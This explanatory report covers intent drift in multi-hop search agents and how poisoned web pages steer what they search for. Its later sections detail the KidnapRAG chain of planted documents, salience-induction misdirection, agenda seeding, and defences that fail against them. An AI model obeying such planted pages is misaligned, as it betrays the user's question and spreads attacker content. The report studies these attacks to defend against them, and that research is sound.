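# Intent drift in multi-hop agentic search: how a poisoned source can change what an agent investigates

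## What does a search agent do between the question and the report?

A search agent is a large language model that answers a question by writing its own search queries, reading the results and using them to choose the next search. The most elaborate kind, the deep research agent, may visit hundreds of web pages over several minutes and then writes a long report with citations. Strangers write most of those pages, and because the agent bases its searches partly on what it has read, a page can change what it looks for next. Intent drift occurs when the agent's working goal moves away from what the user asked. It can happen without anyone intending it, or it can be the aim of an attack that uses a poisoned source, which is a page someone has written or altered to mislead agents that read it.

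### The loop, on a two-hop question

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) uses the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster in the Netherlands. The agent's first search finds the ride's Wikipedia article, which names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not the country of manufacture. A second search, for Mack Rides, leads to the answer, Germany. Each round of searching, reading and planning the next search is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The agent needs the first result to write the second query, because the question doesn't mention Mack Rides. In a sample of questions from *HotpotQA*, a 2018 collection of multi-hop questions, 42% had this structure, in which the reader must find a "bridge entity" before taking the next step.

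The loop is short enough to write down. Let $q$ be the root query, meaning the question as the user first asked it, and let $E_t$ be everything the agent has read after $t$ hops, with $E_0$ empty. Then

$$x_{t+1} = f(q, E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = E_t \cup R(x_{t+1}),$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next query, $f$ is the planner and $R(x)$ stands for the pages that the search tool returns for a query $x$. After $T$ hops the agent writes its answer, $y = g(q, E_T)$. Any query the agent writes after it has read something is a follow-up query. In the example $x_1$ is the question itself, and $x_2 = f(q, E_1)$ is the search for Mack Rides.

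In many agents, the model itself computes $f$, rather than a separate program. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the pattern that later systems build on. The model writes a "thought", which changes nothing in the outside world, then takes an action such as a search, then reads the result. Thoughts and results accumulate in the context, the text the model reads before producing each step. The model therefore plans its next action from a text that contains both the user's question and other people's web pages.

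A later query may depend on $q$ only indirectly. In Trivedi and colleagues' system, the model writes one sentence of reasoning from the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its own earlier sentences, and that sentence becomes the next search query. After the first search, the question affects retrieval only through what the model writes. There is good reason to accept this dependence, because with GPT-3 as the model, alternating between reasoning and search raised the share of needed paragraphs found by 11 to 23 percentage points over a single search on the question, across four question sets.

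Deep research agents repeat the loop on a larger scale. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which the planner splits the root query into subtasks, then retrieves documents and writes a sub-report for each one. If the research goes deeper than one level, every sub-report starts a new round of planning. A hard question can take tens or even hundreds of search calls, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

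### What changes when the system searches only once

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced an older design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves only once, unlike a search agent. It takes the user's input, retrieves the passages that match it best and generates an answer from the input and the passages together. The paper's system drew on 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia. In the notation above, $x_1 = q$, $T = 1$ and $y = g(q, R(q))$. A false passage in $R(q)$ can spoil $y$, but it cannot change what the system searches for, because the only query is the user's input.

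In a search agent, the same false passage is in $E_1$, which is an input to $f$. Suppose the page about Lost Gravity named the wrong manufacturer. The agent would search for that company, find an accurate page about it, and report the wrong country, citing that page. Checking the last source would not expose the error, because the false statement came from the first hop.

How a retriever decides what matches matters too, since a poisoned source has to come up in a search before it can do anything. Many retrievers use embeddings: an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement between two of them,

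$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pan and colleagues rank documents by a weighted sum of this number and BM25, a score based on shared words. The same number can serve to compare queries with each other. In 26,482 recorded runs of one search agent, *ITER* (2026) found a mean similarity of .657 between neighbouring queries in a run and .237 between queries picked at random from different runs.

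### Where the agent keeps the question

A search agent has the user's goal only as text. That text is in the user's first message, and may also be in a written plan, the model's notes and reasoning, and any instructions it writes for other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes all of these. The lead agent saves its plan to an external memory at the start so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates a context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then writes task descriptions for its subagents. When the developers let it write short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the automotive chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. This happened without anyone planting misleading text, because the instruction was too vague to convey the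 goal.

Meanwhile, the retrieved text keeps growing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, examined the context at the end of runs by models with 4 to 35 billion parameters and found that search results and page contents made up over 85% of it. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, warns that outdated results may compete with newer evidence for the model's attention and interfere with the next query. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as runs grew longer. Runs that failed late typically ended with the agent giving up or offering an answer it openly doubted. The study classified runs by how they ended, so its figures don't show how often the agent had already started pursuing a different question.

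Volume is probably not the only factor, though. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models attended much less to retrieved text than to their own reasoning, and that attention to retrieved text fell steeply after the most recent turns. A poisoned page would therefore soon lose most of its direct influence, but whatever the model wrote down after reading it may continue to shape the search. Agents commonly save space by replacing old search results with a placeholder while keeping the reasoning, which would remove the poisoned page but leave any influence it had on that reasoning.

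*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives some support to this worry from a different setting, a simulated stock-trading task. Recent models mostly held to their assigned goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued that agent's drift.

Some designs preserve the original question word for word. *REDSearcher* (2026) deletes the record of past searches once it passes a set length and restarts from that question and a minimal description of the task. *IterResearch* (2025) rebuilds the context at every round from the question, an evolving report and the latest interaction. But the agent compiles that report from the pages it reads, so those pages can still influence $f(q, E_t)$ even though $q$ stays constant.

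### Drift and refinement

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal over time. Intent drift is goal drift in search, where the goal is to find out what the user wanted to know.

A change of direction is refinement rather than drift if answering the follow-up query would help to answer the root query as the user meant it. An agent that never changed course would be of little use for research. Anthropic justifies using agents by the need to pivot and follow leads as they turn up, and *DAGent* (2026), a design for research planners, starts from the premise that any completed subtask may redirect the investigation or overturn an earlier assumption.

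Shared wording is a poor test of whether a search query helps answer the user's question. "Mack Rides headquarters" has no word in common with the question about Lost Gravity but serves it well, whereas a search for accidents on Lost Gravity repeats the ride's name and does not help the user. *Fishing for Answers* (2025) reports a real case that involved no attacker. A user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their housing provident fund contributions. The model rewrote this as a query about time limits for withdrawing money from the fund after resignation. The wording is similar, but recovering contributions from a former employer and withdrawing savings are different legal matters, and the search returned passages about the wrong one. The same problem affects studies that track queries by embedding. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which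 measures the distance between the first and last queries of a run, cautions that this is not the distance from what the user needed to know.

For open-ended questions, where to draw the line will often be a matter of judgement. In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, Jaradeh and Auer propose that researchers declare in advance what is in and out of scope, so that a review of cancer biology does not extend into plant genomics without permission. This helps only users who write such a declaration.

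In a planning hijack, a poisoned source causes the agent to write follow-up queries or subtasks that serve the attacker. The invented manufacturer is a borderline case, because the agent's next query is about the wrong company but the agent is still trying to find out where Lost Gravity was made. If the page had led the agent to investigate the ride's safety instead, its goal would have changed.

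Other papers use "intent drift" and the similar term "intent hijack" for different problems. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent drift" for a failure in long conversations, in which wishes the user has since revised or withdrawn still influence the answer. In this report, the term refers to a change in what the agent investigates while the user's question stays the same. In *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, "intent hijack" is a technique in which a malicious user disguises a harmful request as an academic question to get past the model's refusals.

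### Who the attacker is, and which stage the attack reaches

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University, divides an agent's run into four stages. It also classifies 34 security studies by the stage or stages each one involves.

| Stage | What the agent does | Studies, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Sends queries, selects and fetches pages | 17 |
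| Planning | Splits the question, writes queries, decides whether to follow up, change angle or stop | 9 |
| Evidence integration | Filters the evidence, judges credibility, resolves conflicts | 19 |
| Report generation | Writes the report with its citations | 17 |

The survey identifies a "feedback boundary" between evidence integration and planning, where content the agent has already read determines its later queries and subtasks. This is the dependence of $f$ on $E_t$, and it is the part that researchers have examined least. The figure of nine overstates the coverage, because several of the nine concern malicious users or private information leaking through queries. According to the survey's coding table, only three are attacks that reach the planning stage through retrieved content: FORGE, KidnapRAG and Breadcrumbing, all from 2026. Luo and colleagues add their own experiment on planning.

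The survey also grades attackers by what they can do, and three of its levels are relevant to poisoned sources. At the lowest of these levels, an attacker publishes their own pages but does not know what users will ask and cannot control search rankings. Twenty-three of the 34 studies assume this kind of attacker. Three studies consider a stronger attacker, who edits pages that agents already retrieve often, such as forum threads or encyclopedia entries, and so benefits from their ranking and reputation. Two studies consider an attacker who controls slots in the search results through advertisements, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool, and so does not have to compete for ranking. The search loop gives all of these attackers an opening that single-search systems do not, because a planted page need not match the user's question if any query the agent writes during its search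 retrieves it.

Attackers also vary what they put on the page. Indirect prompt injection hides commands to the model in content it will retrieve. A poisoned source can also work without commands, by making a false statement of the kind the agent is meant to collect, such as the false manufacturer in the roller-coaster example. Luo and colleagues argue that training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text doesn't help in such cases, because the text contains no instructions and the agent's job is to draw conclusions from it.

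Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their aim, but that aim differs between studies. WARP, an attack from 2026, changes about 13 words on a page that agents often retrieve. Agents fetched the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. Either range could be reported as the success rate, but neither shows that a report's conclusion changed. Pan and colleagues object to any yes-or-no scoring of long reports because it records whether a planted claim appears but not how much of the reasoning it distorted. Luo and colleagues counted more than ten incompatible measures of success across the 34 studies, so one paper's percentage may be higher than another's only because its definition of success is easier to meet.

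## How far do queries move from the question when nobody interferes?

To tell whether a poisoned source changed what an agent investigates, we need to know how much the agent's queries would have changed without it. Search engine designers knew before language models that a query can move off topic when a system rewrites it using words from its own results, a problem they call query drift.

### Query drift before agents

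People tend to type short queries, and a useful document may not contain the few words they chose. One remedy is to run the search, add some characteristic words from the top documents to the query, and search again. Engineers call this blind feedback because nobody checks whether those documents are relevant. The added words can bring in relevant documents that the short query missed, but if the top documents are about the wrong subject, the second search returns more like them. Suppose a search for "Lost Gravity", the roller coaster from the earlier example, brings up several pages about the film *Gravity*. The expanded query might include "astronaut" and "orbit", and the second search would then return more about the film than the first.

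Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998), in *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, tried to prevent this drift by choosing more carefully which documents to take new query words from. They filtered the first results, using either hand-written conditions on the words a document had to contain or an automatic method based on how often words occur together. Filtering often prevented the drift and made the results substantially more precise, and the automatic method did about as well as the best manual one.

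Repetition makes the problem worse. In 2005 Kurland, Lee and Domshlak, in *Better than the Real Thing?*, replaced the query altogether, using the best-matching documents as the next round's queries, and so on for several rounds. They warned that a few irrelevant documents in an early round could seriously skew all the later ones. Their countermeasures, which they described as "re-anchoring", included limiting the number of rounds and scoring each document $d$ by

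$$\lambda\, S(d) + (1-\lambda)\, p_d(q),$$

where $S(d)$ is the score from the feedback rounds, $p_d(q)$ measures how well the document matches the original query $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With such measures in place, the method beat a standard single search on several large collections. So borrowing from results could pay off even over several rounds.

A search agent has an advantage over these systems because a language model can recognize that a page about a film has nothing to do with a roller coaster. But an agent can also drift further from the question. Blind feedback usually adds words to the user's query, whereas an agent writes each query from scratch and may leave out every word the user typed.

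### What agents do from one query to the next

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long et al., 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research use, between June and December 2025. The service searches fixed copies of the web, so the researchers could rerun old queries to reconstruct the results. Its log does not record which model sent a query, what instructions the model had or what the user had asked.

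The researchers therefore had to work out which queries belonged together. They trained a classifier to judge whether two queries from the same IP address served the same research task, and it agreed with a language model's labels on 94% of test pairs. They added each new query to the session whose latest query was the best match, according to the classifier. If no session scored high enough, or the gap exceeded ten minutes, the query started a new session. This produced 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half contained a single query, and about 90% of the others had ten or fewer.

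That procedure limits how useful these sessions are as a baseline. A jump to an unrelated subject would usually start a new session in the data, so the study cannot show how often agents make such jumps. Gradual drift could still occur within a session, because the classifier compares each new query with the session's latest query, never with its first.

A language model then sorted about 339,000 steps, each from one query to the next, into four types. In the table below, similarity is the cosine similarity of the two queries' embeddings. Overlap is the number of documents that both searches returned, divided by the number that at least one returned.

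| Type of step | Example from the log | Share of steps | Similarity | Overlap of results | New terms found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: another side of the topic | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels", then "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37% | .55 | 7% | 70% |
| Repetition: the same query, reworded or not | "Handi-Snacks parent company", then "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32% | .97 | 78% | 21% |
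| Specialization: a narrower query | "Recent climate data Durban", then "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22% | .78 | 23% | 78% |
| Generalization: a broader query | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship", then "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9% | .80 | 23% | 53% |

The most common step thus changes the query's angle and brings in almost entirely different documents. Even narrowing or broadening a query replaces most of the results. The RE-Searcher paper also found that results are sensitive to small changes in the query.

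The labelling model had to choose one of the four labels, and none of them fits a query that has left the topic. Its definition of exploration covers only changes within the same topic. Nobody could check the 37% against what users wanted, since the log doesn't contain their questions.

Ning and colleagues also measured the distance between the first and last queries of a session, as one minus their cosine similarity. It averaged 0.21 for sessions that sought facts, 0.22 for how-to sessions and 0.28 for sessions that called for comparison or analysis. Queries moved furthest in the analytical sessions, even though these were no longer than the fact-seeking ones, at about four queries each. Fact-seeking agents tended to repeat themselves, and by the ninth step 43% of their moves were repetitions. People use deep research agents largely for analytical questions, so a fairly large distance between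 the first and last queries should be expected in those agents' sessions.

### Where the new words come from

The last column of the table is the study's most useful measure for present purposes, the context-driven term adoption rate (CTAR). Let $N$ be the set of words that are in the new query but not in the one before it, ignoring common words such as "the", and let $C$ be the set of words in the results that earlier searches returned. Then

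$$\mathrm{CTAR} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N|}.$$

CTAR averaged 54.35% when $C$ covered all earlier results and 48.54% when it covered only the latest ones. Repetitions lower these averages, partly because a step that introduces no new word counts as zero. Based on the study's figures, excluding repetitions raises the average for all earlier results to about 70%.

A match doesn't prove that the agent took the word from a page. In one session an agent narrowed its search from Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796, which a language model could do without a search result. The formula doesn't correct for chance matches, which become more likely as the service returns more text. It also counts a word as new if the previous query lacked it, even if the user's question contained it. But it doesn't count paraphrases, so it may also miss real borrowing. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that a high CTAR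 does not establish that the results caused the reformulation.

The apparent influence of the most recent results calls for the same caution. Adding every earlier result to the latest ones raised CTAR by only 5.81 percentage points, and the match was weaker for older results. This is probably partly because the agent reads a set of results and then writes a query to follow up on what it found, as it does with Mack Rides. Attention probably contributes too, given the earlier finding that models attend much less to retrieved text once it is a few turns old. But some of the effect is an artifact of the measurement, because successive searches return many of the same documents, so the latest results already contain much of the older evidence. In the runs that *ITER* examined, all ten results of the first search were new, but from the eighth search onward only 3.9 of every ten were.

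In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. These commercial assistants also often rewrote their queries using information from the conversation and from pages they had already retrieved. Because the logs include the users' messages, they are better evidence of ordinary agents combining these two sources than the DeepResearchGym log is.

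New words can also come from the model's own memory, especially when the question is vague, so an agent can drift without any influence from its sources. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed details such as the period, the population or the technical terms from questions in three collections, then ran three deep research agents on both versions. With the vaguer questions, the last query was further from the first, and the searches returned more documents the agent had not seen before. But the agents did not draw more on what they had retrieved. Their queries contained fewer words from the user's question and more words that the researchers could not trace to the question, earlier queries or any retrieved document. The resulting reports met the users' needs less well, but their citations were no less sound, so checking the citations would not reveal the drift.

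### How closely the queries in a run stay together

*ITER* also measures query similarity during normal search, using complete runs, so the researchers did not have to guess where one ended. The 26,482 runs all came from Tongyi-DeepResearch, working with four different retrievers. Mean similarity was .657 for neighbouring queries, .575 for queries further apart in the same run, and .237 for queries from different runs. Queries in a run thus spread out somewhat, but they remain much closer to one another than to queries about something else. These values are not directly comparable with those of Ning and colleagues because embedding models differ in the scores they give.

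The averages compare the agent's queries with each other, not with the root query, so a run can have high similarity even if it drifted from the user's question. If an agent picked the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity at the first hop and spent the next ten queries on that company, those queries would closely resemble one another.

Queries may also stay close to the question because agents keep returning to earlier queries. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tended to alternate between rewriting a query substantially and resubmitting an earlier one, and that they added or removed single terms only in the early rounds. In the *ITER* data, 54.9% of the documents that an agent had opened appeared again in a later search, and 44% of those reappearances were ranked first. A misleading page would presumably reappear in the same way.

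How much queries normally move depends heavily on the agent, so a pivot rate that would be alarming in one may be routine in another. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) counted a move as a pivot when two successive queries shared less than a quarter of their words. For Kimi K2.6, 70% of moves were pivots, and it found more distinct documents than any other agent in the comparison. GLM 5.1, the strongest agent, tended to settle on a candidate early and verify it. It needed about 11 search rounds per question, while Kimi K2.6 and two others needed 27 to 32. On one question, GLM 5.1 identified the author it was looking for in 19 turns, while Kimi K2.6 used 90 without reaching an answer. Neither style was better on every question, because committing early only helps if the question offers something to commit to.

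### Which part of the request suffers most

Similarity scores are a poor measure of whether an agent respects the limits of a request. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,111 requests for computer science papers. Of these, 317 were "scope-controlled", meaning that they set explicit boundaries, often by excluding something. One asks for papers on software maintenance tools but not static analysis tools. The study measured recall at 100, the share of the listed correct papers that appear in a system's first 100 results. The table compares the scope-controlled requests with those that ask for papers using a particular method.

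| System | How it searches | Method requests | Scope-controlled requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | Once, by embedding | .300 | .087 |
| Hybrid retrieval | Once, by embedding and shared words | .303 | .091 |
| PaSa | Repeatedly, as an agent | .345 | .193 |
| SPAR | Repeatedly, as an agent | .333 | .188 |
| PaperScout | Repeatedly, as an agent | .408 | .182 |

The three agents found fewer than one in five of the correct papers when the request set a boundary. This is evidence that such requests are difficult, but it doesn't show that the agents drifted. The systems that search only once did even worse, and they have no later hops in which to drift. If agents failed mainly by forgetting the boundary as they searched, repeated searching would probably help little on these requests, yet it roughly doubled recall. The agents may still have missed some papers through drift. Showing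 that would require finding runs that followed an exclusion in their first queries and broke it later, which the study did not track.

The paper offers drift as one possible explanation. A search system may treat an excluded term as something to look for, and an agent that follows citations from the resulting papers would move further into the area the user had ruled out. In one case, the request was for work on remote replication, excluding local replication. All three agents used the excluded concept as a search keyword and found none of the eight correct papers.

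Some of the low recall may come from the answer lists, which the researchers compiled automatically. The list for the request about software maintenance tools has 12 papers, almost all on repairing or locating bugs, though papers on many other tools seem to qualify. But the gap remained in a set of 100 requests whose answers doctoral researchers had reviewed. On that set, the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, found 82% of the correct papers when a request named a dataset or other experimental setting and 41% when it set a boundary. The 41% figure comes from only 21 requests.

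An agent can also easily lose a request's boundaries, such as exclusions, when it shortens the request into a query. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the assistants' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Leaving out an exclusion barely changes a query's topic, so a similarity score may not reflect the loss.

### Why movement alone is no sign of attack

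Agents normally change angle, bring in new documents and use words from what they have read. A planted page that introduced a new subject could produce a step with the same features. A detector that flagged every such step would flag more than a third of the ordinary steps in the DeepResearchGym sample. To attribute a change to an attack, an experimenter needs to run the same agent on the same question without the planted page, preferably several times, and then judge whether the extra queries still help answer the user's question.

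## How does a page the agent has read decide what it searches for next?

A page can change an agent's next search by giving a command that the model obeys. It can also offer a lead, which the model follows because it seems to help answer the user's question. Or it can introduce a new criterion for a good answer. Many defences look for commands, but leads and criteria can change the search without one.

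### Commands, leads and criteria

A page about Lost Gravity, the roller coaster from the earlier example, could contain a hidden instruction for any AI system to search for a particular hotel. An agent that runs this search has obeyed a command, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection. The page could instead falsely state that Mack Rides had the ride built at another company's factory. A diligent agent would follow this lead and look up the factory, because its location would settle where the ride was manufactured.

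The criteria a page proposes for answering a question matter most when the question is open-ended. If the user asks whether the roller coaster Lost Gravity suits nervous riders, a page might claim that the best way to judge is by some obscure measurement of the track, and the agent may then devote its searches to that measurement. Luo and colleagues devised an attack that works this way, called agenda seeding.

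An agent never needs to obey commands in retrieved text to do research, so in principle a model could learn to ignore them all without searching any worse. But it does need to follow leads in that text to answer multi-hop questions, and it cannot tell a false lead from a true one until it checks.

Restricting an agent to searches that resemble the user's question could also make it miss useful evidence. *Harness-Search* (2026) presents a search system made of several cooperating agents. The system's later queries stayed unlike its first one, which gave it a chance to find evidence that the first search had missed, while several competing systems increasingly returned to their initial wording.

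A page can contain both a command and a lead. To tell which one prompted a search, it helps to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to run that search if the command were removed.

### A misleading lead made of true statements

*Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that leads on a page can steer an agent's next search without commands. The attack changes only which true statements stand out, so that the agent searches for the wrong name next. It adds no false statements or instructions.

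In their example, an agent must find which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The right answer is idarucizumab. The altered page gives more prominence to warfarin, a different blood thinner, and mentions a true connection between the two. The agent then reads about reversing warfarin and answers "vitamin K". Each statement it relied on is true, but some are about the wrong drug.

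The main test used 144 three-hop questions about companies and medicines, all of which GPT-5.1 answered correctly without interference. For each question, the attack software could alter the pages up to six times and see what the agent searched for after each attempt. It got the agent to search for something outside the correct chain in 83.3% of cases and changed the final answer in 63.2%. The altered pages contained no commands, so a detector for injected commands lowered the first figure only to 82.6%, and separating retrieved text from the model's instructions lowered it only to 81.2%.

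The 83.3% includes any departure from the correct chain. The agent searched for the specific wrong name the attacker wanted in 52.1% of cases. The researchers also chose questions whose source pages contained plausible wrong names, and their search tool matched each search directly to a page by title. With an ordinary embedding retriever that returned three pages, the rate was 75.0%. When they reused the altered pages on 14 other combinations of model and agent design, without adapting them, between 48% and 68% of attacks succeeded.

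These agents were still trying to answer the user's question. A full planning hijack makes the agent pursue something else.

### How KidnapRAG leads an agent away from the question

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does this over several hops. The attacker first asks the agent the question and notes the search queries its interface displays. The attacker then publishes documents that match those queries. These attracting documents state that the facts the agent expects to find are errors and recommend a different search, supposedly to resolve the problem. That search brings up sustaining documents, which state that the agent's search is on track and recommend another one. The last search brings up final documents containing the attacker's answer. The attacker has to write new attracting documents for each query but can reuse the others for any question.

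In one example, the user asks whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. An attracting document claims that Broughtonia is not a valid name and tells the agent to look for a quotation by an invented person. The agent runs five searches about this person and then gives the attacker's phrase as its answer.

Two older attacks failed on the same question. One commanded the model to ignore its task, and the other asserted a false answer. Both times, the agent kept to the original question and searched for Laeliocattleya next. An agent can often recover from a single misleading page because the question is still in its context and a search on the real subject is likely to return genuine pages. Luo and colleagues cite another attack study, which also observed that agents follow up and cross-check, often weakening the effect of a single planted page.

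The invented name makes such recovery harder. Only the attacker's documents mention a person who does not exist, so they rank highly without further effort, and no genuine page about that person can contradict them. A planted page about orchids would have to compete with genuine pages about orchids among the 5.2 million documents in the HotpotQA test. The attacker also prepared five versions of each document. WebThinker, one of the two agents in the study, received five results per search, so these versions could fill the entire list.

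*EcoGEO* (2026) similarly divides the work to promote a product. An entry page that resembles a buying guide attracts the agent, and its linked pages continue to feature the product.

KidnapRAG tests a mixture of leads and commands rather than leads alone. Its documents contain direct instructions to the model to run the recommended searches, and the final documents contain instructions to output the attacker's phrase. In the orchid example, the agent's stated reason for its first search about the invented person was "I need to follow the instructions".

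### How often the attack worked

Choi and colleagues used 100 multi-hop questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. They ran ReAct, which alternates thoughts and actions, with two general-purpose models, and WebThinker, an agent designed for reasoning models, with two reasoning models. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained a harmful phrase they had chosen. The phrase was the same for every question, so an agent was very unlikely to produce it through an ordinary research mistake.

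In the table below, the figures in parentheses are the highest success rates among seven other attacks that used the same number of documents and the same help with ranking.

| Agent and model | Correct answers on HotpotQA, without and with the attack | Success on HotpotQA | Success on MuSiQue | Success on 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 68%, 20% | 39% (35%) | 66% (61%) | 54% (53%) |
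| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 75%, 20% | 64% (16%) | 78% (21%) | 62% (18%) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 71%, 35% | 51% (4%) | 57% (18%) | 46% (8%) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68%, 46% | 23% (9%) | 53% (7%) | 39% (10%) |

KidnapRAG had the highest success rate in all twelve comparisons, but its lead over the next best attack was not statistically significant for Qwen2.5 on any of the three collections. Qwen2.5 was nearly as likely to obey a plain command containing the false claim that the original task was already finished, while the other three models usually ignored such commands. Five of the rival attacks used the same instruction as KidnapRAG's final documents, so KidnapRAG's advantage on those three models seems to come from the searches leading up to the instruction.

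The success rates in the table somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. The researchers tried five versions, with zero to four sustaining stages, and each figure matches the result of whichever version did best on those same questions. For QwQ on HotpotQA, the other versions succeeded in 19% to 45% of runs.

### What each kind of document contributes

The researchers also removed one kind of document at a time, and in a separate test merged all three kinds into one. The table gives the resulting success rates on HotpotQA.

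| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.3 | QwQ | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39% | 64% | 51% | 23% |
| No attracting documents | 21% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| No sustaining documents | 28% | 51% | 19% | 3% |
| No final documents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three merged into one | 12% | 19% | 6% | 5% |

Merging the documents delivered the same content in a single hop, and the attack's success rate fell by more than two thirds for every model. This is the study's best evidence that the sequence of searches matters, not just the text. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, the attack on Qwen2.5 succeeded in 54% of runs with or without the sustaining documents.

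Without the final documents, the attack's success rate was bound to be zero, because no other document contained the attacker's phrase. But the ReAct agents still gave the correct answer in only 24% of runs with Qwen2.5 and 18% with Llama, about as rarely as under the complete attack, so sending them on a pointless search was enough to make most of their answers wrong. WebThinker was correct in 61% of runs with QwQ and 60% with DeepSeek-R1, not far below its unattacked 71% and 68%, which suggests that it often returned to the original question.

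Wasted searches may not account for all of the ReAct agents' losses, since the attracting documents also contradict the right answer and take up places in the results. The comparison also does not show that WebThinker is the safer design. WebThinker ran with different models, which could write up to 4,096 tokens at a time, while the ReAct agents had only 100 tokens per step to notice that something was wrong.

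### Defences and limits

Choi and colleagues tested three defences, each applied at every hop. Sandwich reminds the model of its task after the retrieved text, Spotlighting marks retrieved text as external data, and RAGDefender filters out suspicious documents. No defence worked well for all four models. All three helped QwQ on HotpotQA, where the attack's success rate fell from 51% to between 10% and 18%. But with Sandwich, Llama still gave the attacker's phrase in 66% of runs, slightly more than without it, and with RAGDefender, Qwen2.5's rate rose from 39% to 47%.

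The attacker in the main experiment has the advantage of knowing the question in advance, seeing the agent's queries and planting five documents for each one. When the researchers hid WebThinker's queries and reasoning from the attacker, the attack's success rate fell in five of the six combinations of model and question collection and stayed the same in the other. The resulting rates were between 23% and 38%. So the attack does not depend entirely on seeing the queries, but this attacker still knew the question. On the open web, planted pages would also have to get into a search engine's index and past its filters.

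All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the success rates measured on them may not carry over to current models. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested other attacks on newer models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2) using HotpotQA. Swapping facts in a document succeeded in at most 8% of runs, while AuthChain, a more elaborate attack, succeeded in 5% to 55%, depending on the model and test condition. These attacks aim to plant a false answer, so the results do not show how often newer models would follow a chain of irrelevant searches.

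### How long does an agent stay off course?

A toy model makes it easier to see why the sustaining documents matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Suppose a misleading page has taken an agent off course, and at each later hop the agent returns to the user's goal with probability $r$. If it never strays again after returning, then

$$P(\text{still off course after } n \text{ hops}) = (1-r)^n.$$

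After three hops, the chance that the agent is still off course is 51% if $r = 0.2$ and 6% if $r = 0.6$. An agent that is fairly good at noticing its mistake will usually recover from one misleading page if it has a few hops left.

The formula assumes that $r$ is the same at every hop, whatever the agent has read in the meantime. Sustaining documents break this assumption because they aim to make the agent less likely to return. If the probability of returning at hop $t$ is $r_t$, the chance of still being off course is

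$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n).$$

Suppose $r_1 = 0.6$, but sustaining documents reduce $r_2$ to 0.2 and $r_3$ to 0.1. The chance that the agent is still off course after three hops is then 29%, compared with 6% if $r_2$ and $r_3$ were also 0.6.

KidnapRAG's results don't fit a constant $r$. Each sustaining stage adds a hop at which the agent could return to the question, so if $r$ were constant and the agent were equally likely to accept the final document whenever it reached it, adding stages could only lower the attack's success rate. But with QwQ on HotpotQA, the success rate rose from 19% with no sustaining stage to 26% with one, 45% with two and 51% with three. The sustaining documents must have made the agent less likely to return, more likely to accept the final document, or both. A fourth stage reduced the success rate to 31%, perhaps because it gave the agent another chance to notice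 the problem.

Longer research also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if each hop has an independent 30% chance of an error, a three-hop chain has a 66% chance of containing at least one. If an agent could repeatedly go off course and return, with probability $p$ of leaving at each hop and probability $r$ of returning, it would spend a fraction $p/(p+r)$ of its hops off course in the long run. With $p = 0.3$, that fraction is a third if $r = 0.6$ and 60% if $r = 0.2$. Extra hops help an agent recover from one planted page, but they would not keep it on course if it kept reading new ones.

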